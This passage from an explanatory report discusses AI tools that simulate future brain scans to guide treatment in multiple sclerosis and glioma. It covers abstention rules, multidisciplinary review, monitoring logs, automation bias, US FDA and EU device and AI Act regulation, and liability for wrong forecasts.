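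Software can prevent some errors by refusing to generate a forecast when its training data contain too few cases similar to the patient and the proposed treatment. CaMeWM, the liver-tumour simulator that Fan and colleagues describe, follows such a rule. This leaves out patients with unusual disease, whose doctors have the least evidence and may most want a forecast. Developers also have to decide how similar the cases must be. A strict limit can make the software useless, while a loose one lets through the cases it was meant to stop. Doctors may also assume that software which refuses some requests must be right about the rest, although it can be wrong about an ordinary patient.

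A multidisciplinary board, in which specialists discuss a patient together, can contribute knowledge that the model lacks. A radiation oncologist may recognise that predicted growth could be pseudoprogression, and a nurse may know that the patient is too frail for the treatment that looks best. The benefit depends on how independently the members think. If three reviewers each had a 30 percent chance of noticing an error and judged independently, the board would miss 34 percent of errors ($0.7^3$). If all three relied on the same clue, it would miss 70 percent. The members should therefore hear the patient's history and give an opinion before they see the generated scan. Because a board takes up several specialists' time and can delay treatment, a hospital could reserve it for cases where the forecast has changed the doctor's plan.

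Real follow-up scans should stay on their usual schedule, even when the forecast is reassuring, because this limits how long an error can go unnoticed. The hospital gives up the savings that Huisman and colleagues hoped for from scanning low-risk patients less often, and those patients still have to travel for each scan. A trial could eventually show that longer intervals between scans are safe for some of them.

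### Keeping score after the tool is in use

Those follow-up scans are useful to the hospital only if it has kept the forecasts. For each patient, it should log the generated scans, the stated probabilities, the software version, the doctor's original plan and the treatment the patient received. It can then compare the forecast for that treatment with the real scan. The log should mark the forecasts for other treatments as untested so that nobody counts them as successes.

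A hospital needs to log many patients before it can detect a problem. Suppose 20 percent of clean forecasts are normally wrong, and a change of scanner raises this to 30 percent. If the hospital raises an alarm when at least 16 of 50 clean forecasts are wrong, it would have about a 3 percent chance of a false alarm at the old error rate and only a 43 percent chance of detecting the increase. With 200 clean forecasts and an alarm at 51 errors, the chance of detection rises to about 93 percent and the chance of a false alarm hardly changes. At the McGill model's rate of clean forecasts, that would take about 330 patients, so most hospitals would have to pool their logs.

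Software updates complicate the comparison, because results from the old version may not apply to the new one. Elnaeem recommends that departments recheck automated measurements whenever the version changes, since manufacturers can, under plans agreed with regulators in advance, release updates that alter performance. A hospital using a treatment simulator would need to recheck its forecasts too, and couldn't finish until patients assessed with the new version had returned for follow-up scans.

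Finally, a named person who sees the results from every clinic has to act on the log. That person can tell whether wrong forecasts are just bad luck, which a neurologist who sees two in a year can't. The hospital should let that person suspend the software without asking the research group that built it, and should set the alarm threshold before the software is used for the first patient. This takes staff time and will occasionally lead to an unnecessary suspension, but a suspension does little harm because doctors can treat multiple sclerosis and glioma without the simulator.

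### A consultation with the safeguards in place

Suppose the 34-year-old woman attends a clinic that uses a calibrated successor to the McGill model. Her neurologist takes her history, reads her real scan and records a plan to start ocrelizumab and an estimated 40 percent chance of a new lesion in her first year on interferon.

The software then checks its training data and finds enough similar patients who were randomly assigned to one of the two drugs, so it compares the drugs. When the neurologist asks about dimethyl fumarate, it gives no comparison, because no randomised trial in its data connects that drug with ocrelizumab.

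A new lesion appears in 20 of the 100 lesion maps generated for interferon and in one of those generated for ocrelizumab. The screen shows these numbers above a few labelled maps. It also shows that 24 of 118 earlier patients with similar forecasts, or about 20 percent, developed a lesion on interferon. The neurologist tells the woman that about one in five people like her would have new damage within the year on interferon.

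Under the threshold rule, a 20 percent risk justifies interferon only if the patient considers a missed lesion less than four times as bad as taking ocrelizumab unnecessarily. She works with small children and often catches their infections, so she puts the ratio at about two and prefers interferon. The neurologist records the change of plan and the reason, then takes the case to the clinic's weekly meeting. Colleagues hear the patient's history before they see the maps, and agree that her choice is reasonable as long as she has her usual MRI after a year.

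That MRI shows two new lesions, and she switches to ocrelizumab. She has had a year of weaker protection, but the scan took place on time, so the damage was not missed for longer. The forecast may still have been right, because one in five such patients is expected to develop a lesion. The person responsible for the software logs her result and would suspend the software only if too many similar patients had the same outcome.

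If she had chosen ocrelizumab, the log would have gained one more result for that drug and none for interferon, the drug her decision depended on.

The consultation with the 58-year-old man would be shorter. His doctor would ask for a forecast at 48 gray, and the software would not produce one because no similar patient in its data received that dose. The doctor and patient would discuss the standard 60 gray using evidence from trials, without a picture of what a lower dose might do.

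### When software counts as a medical device in the United States

American law treats decision-support software as a medical device unless it meets all four criteria that Congress set in 2016. The FDA's latest guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets those criteria but is not binding. It dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued earlier that month.

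| To escape the device rules, the software must | A simulator that starts from an MRI |
|---|---|
| Not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or similar signal | Fails |
| Work from medical information such as symptoms, test results and written reports | Fails |
| Support a professional's decision without giving a specific directive | Depends on whether it compares options or picks one |
| Let the professional review the basis of its advice independently | Doubtful, since the basis is a pattern learned from past scans |

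The FDA treats software that analyses a patient's medical images as a device, even if a professional reviews its output. One of the agency's examples is software that uses CT or MRI scans to create a radiotherapy plan, which a professional then reviews. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, includes another example. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from the diagnosis, age, other illnesses and the patient's preferences. If the same software also analyses a PET scan, it is a device under full oversight.

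The generators of future brain scans described so far all start from MRI scans, so one sold in the United States for choosing treatment would be a medical device. A simpler calculator that estimated the risk on each drug from the number of lesions in a radiologist's written report might not be a device, because the FDA counts that input as medical information. To fall outside the definition, it would still have to meet the other criteria, including the one on independent review.

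Automation bias matters for that last criterion. The FDA defines the bias to include both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared, and it notes in its guidance that the bias gets worse when doctors have little time. The agency therefore considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when it judges whether a doctor can review the advice independently.

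To meet the criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the training data, the validation results and any groups in which performance is untested or varies widely. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. These disclosures would also be useful for a treatment simulator, although they could not exempt it. A neurologist could see from them that a model was trained on 21 patients, but not whether its forecast for a new patient was right.

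Classifying a simulator as a device doesn't by itself set the standard it has to meet. The guidance leaves the requirements for particular devices to other rules, and the FDA's questions about how to assess generative AI were still open for comment in October 2026.

### European device law and the AI Act

Two sets of rules apply in the European Union. The first, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, covers software that a manufacturer intends for diagnosis, prediction or treatment. Software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs at least to class IIa, and to a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in class IIa and above before they are sold. A simulator used to lower a glioblastoma patient's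 radiation dose would probably belong to class III, the highest, because too low a dose could shorten the patient's life.

The regulation has an exception for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself. The hospital does not need a notified body if it meets several conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It must still satisfy the basic safety requirements, review its experience with the device and correct problems. This exception matters because the code for Brain-WM and 3D-GlioPREDICT is already online.

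The second set of rules, the AI Act of 2024, classifies an AI product as high-risk if it falls under certain product laws, including the Medical Device Regulation, and must undergo an outside assessment. A commercial treatment simulator would therefore be high-risk. One that a hospital built for itself might not be, because it may not need an outside assessment, even though the danger to patients would be the same.

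Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions automation bias by name. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, and to remain aware that they may tend towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to give its overseers competence, training, authority and support.

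Awareness is a weak remedy for over-trust, since neither scepticism about AI nor a course on it reliably protected doctors from wrong advice in the experiments described earlier. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also see difficulties in enforcing a duty to raise awareness. An inspector could easily confirm that a treatment simulator's manual warns about over-reliance, but would find it much harder to establish whether a neurologist with ten minutes per patient had kept the warning in mind.

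None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of new systems that generate synthetic content must mark it |
| 2 December 2026 | The same duty reaches systems already on the market before August |
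| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which duties device law already covers |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans after sale |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules, including human oversight, begin to apply to medical devices |

If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. A simulator that reached hospitals in early 2028 could therefore remain in use for years without the oversight features that Article 14 requires.

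Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight, could also be narrowed. The European Union now allows the Commission to limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law gives equal or better protection, but not the hospital's duties in Article 26. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also simplify device law and change the AI Act's list of product laws. Machinery moved to a separate part of that list in July, and most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. If medical devices were moved there too, human oversight would depend largely on what device law required.

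Two weaker duties already apply. Organisations that provide or use AI must support their staff's understanding of it, but since July 2026 the law has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level. Providers of systems that generate synthetic images must also mark their output. RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act* explains that the marks must be machine-readable so that software can detect them. The ordinary meaning of "synthetic image" includes a generated brain scan. But a neurologist looking at a printout can't read a mark made only for computers, so hospitals would still need the visible label.

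In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also cover software intended for diagnosis or treatment. Since June 2025, manufacturers there have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, but a British company would have to comply with it to sell a simulator in the EU. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation, so the proposed changes to that regulation matter there as well. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* covers these changes.

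### Who is liable when the forecast is wrong

Elnaeem finds that no framework currently transfers any responsibility for treatment decisions to software, and that legal analyses consistently place it with the operator and the supervising clinician. But this doesn't settle who should pay when a generated scan misleads a careful doctor.

In England, a patient could sue the hospital trust as the doctor's employer, or for failing to provide a safe system of care. The patient might also sue the developer. Holm and colleagues point out that it can be hard to know whom to sue, because the error might come from the patient's data, the model or the doctor's use of it. The patient has to prove that someone breached a duty and that the breach caused foreseeable harm.

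Whether a doctor who followed wrong advice was negligent depends on what a competent doctor would have done. Holm and colleagues argue that doctors are usually not negligent if they rightly believe that a system performs better than they do. That argument gives little protection to a neurologist who relies on a treatment simulator today, because nobody has shown that simulators predict the effects of treatment better than neurologists do. It would be particularly hard to defend a lower radiation dose based on images that the developers generated solely for demonstration.

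A neurologist who rejects a forecast and follows accepted guidelines is in a stronger legal position, even if the forecast proves correct, because an experimental tool doesn't define good care. This could change if simulators became routine and trials showed that patients did better with them. A neurologist who had overruled a correct warning might then have to explain why, and the patient's lawyer would have a record of the decision in the hospital's log. Fear of such claims could push doctors to follow warnings they doubted, as it did with some of the radiologists in the aneurysm study.

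Causation may be harder to prove than negligence. If the woman develops lesions on interferon after a wrongly reassuring forecast, her lawyer can point to randomised trials in which ocrelizumab prevented nearly all new lesions, but it would be harder to prove that her lesions caused a later disability. If the man's tumour returns after a reduced dose, the hospital can reply that glioblastoma usually returns after the full dose too. He would have to show that 60 gray would have given him more time, without any scan showing how his brain would have responded to that dose.

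Claims against a simulator's developer could fall under a new EU product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. In some technically complex cases, courts can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. But a simulator that accurately estimates a 20 percent risk of a bad outcome is not obviously defective when a patient has that outcome. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so if a hospital downloads research code and uses it to choose treatments, much of the liability could stay with the hospital. In the United States, malpractice is mainly a matter of state law, and FDA clearance of a simulator would not decide whether a doctor had used it competently.

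Holm and colleagues would avoid these disputes through no-fault compensation. In New Zealand, patients can receive payments for a treatment injury without proving negligence. The injury must not be a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given the patient's underlying condition. No-fault schemes are meant to make it easier for doctors to report errors, which could help hospitals find failing software. Critics object that the schemes cost more and weaken a deterrent to careless treatment.

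Even New Zealand's scheme might not help the two patients. Multiple sclerosis ordinarily causes new lesions and glioblastoma ordinarily regrows, so an official could reasonably conclude that their diseases had injured them rather than their treatment, although a different treatment might have prevented the harm.
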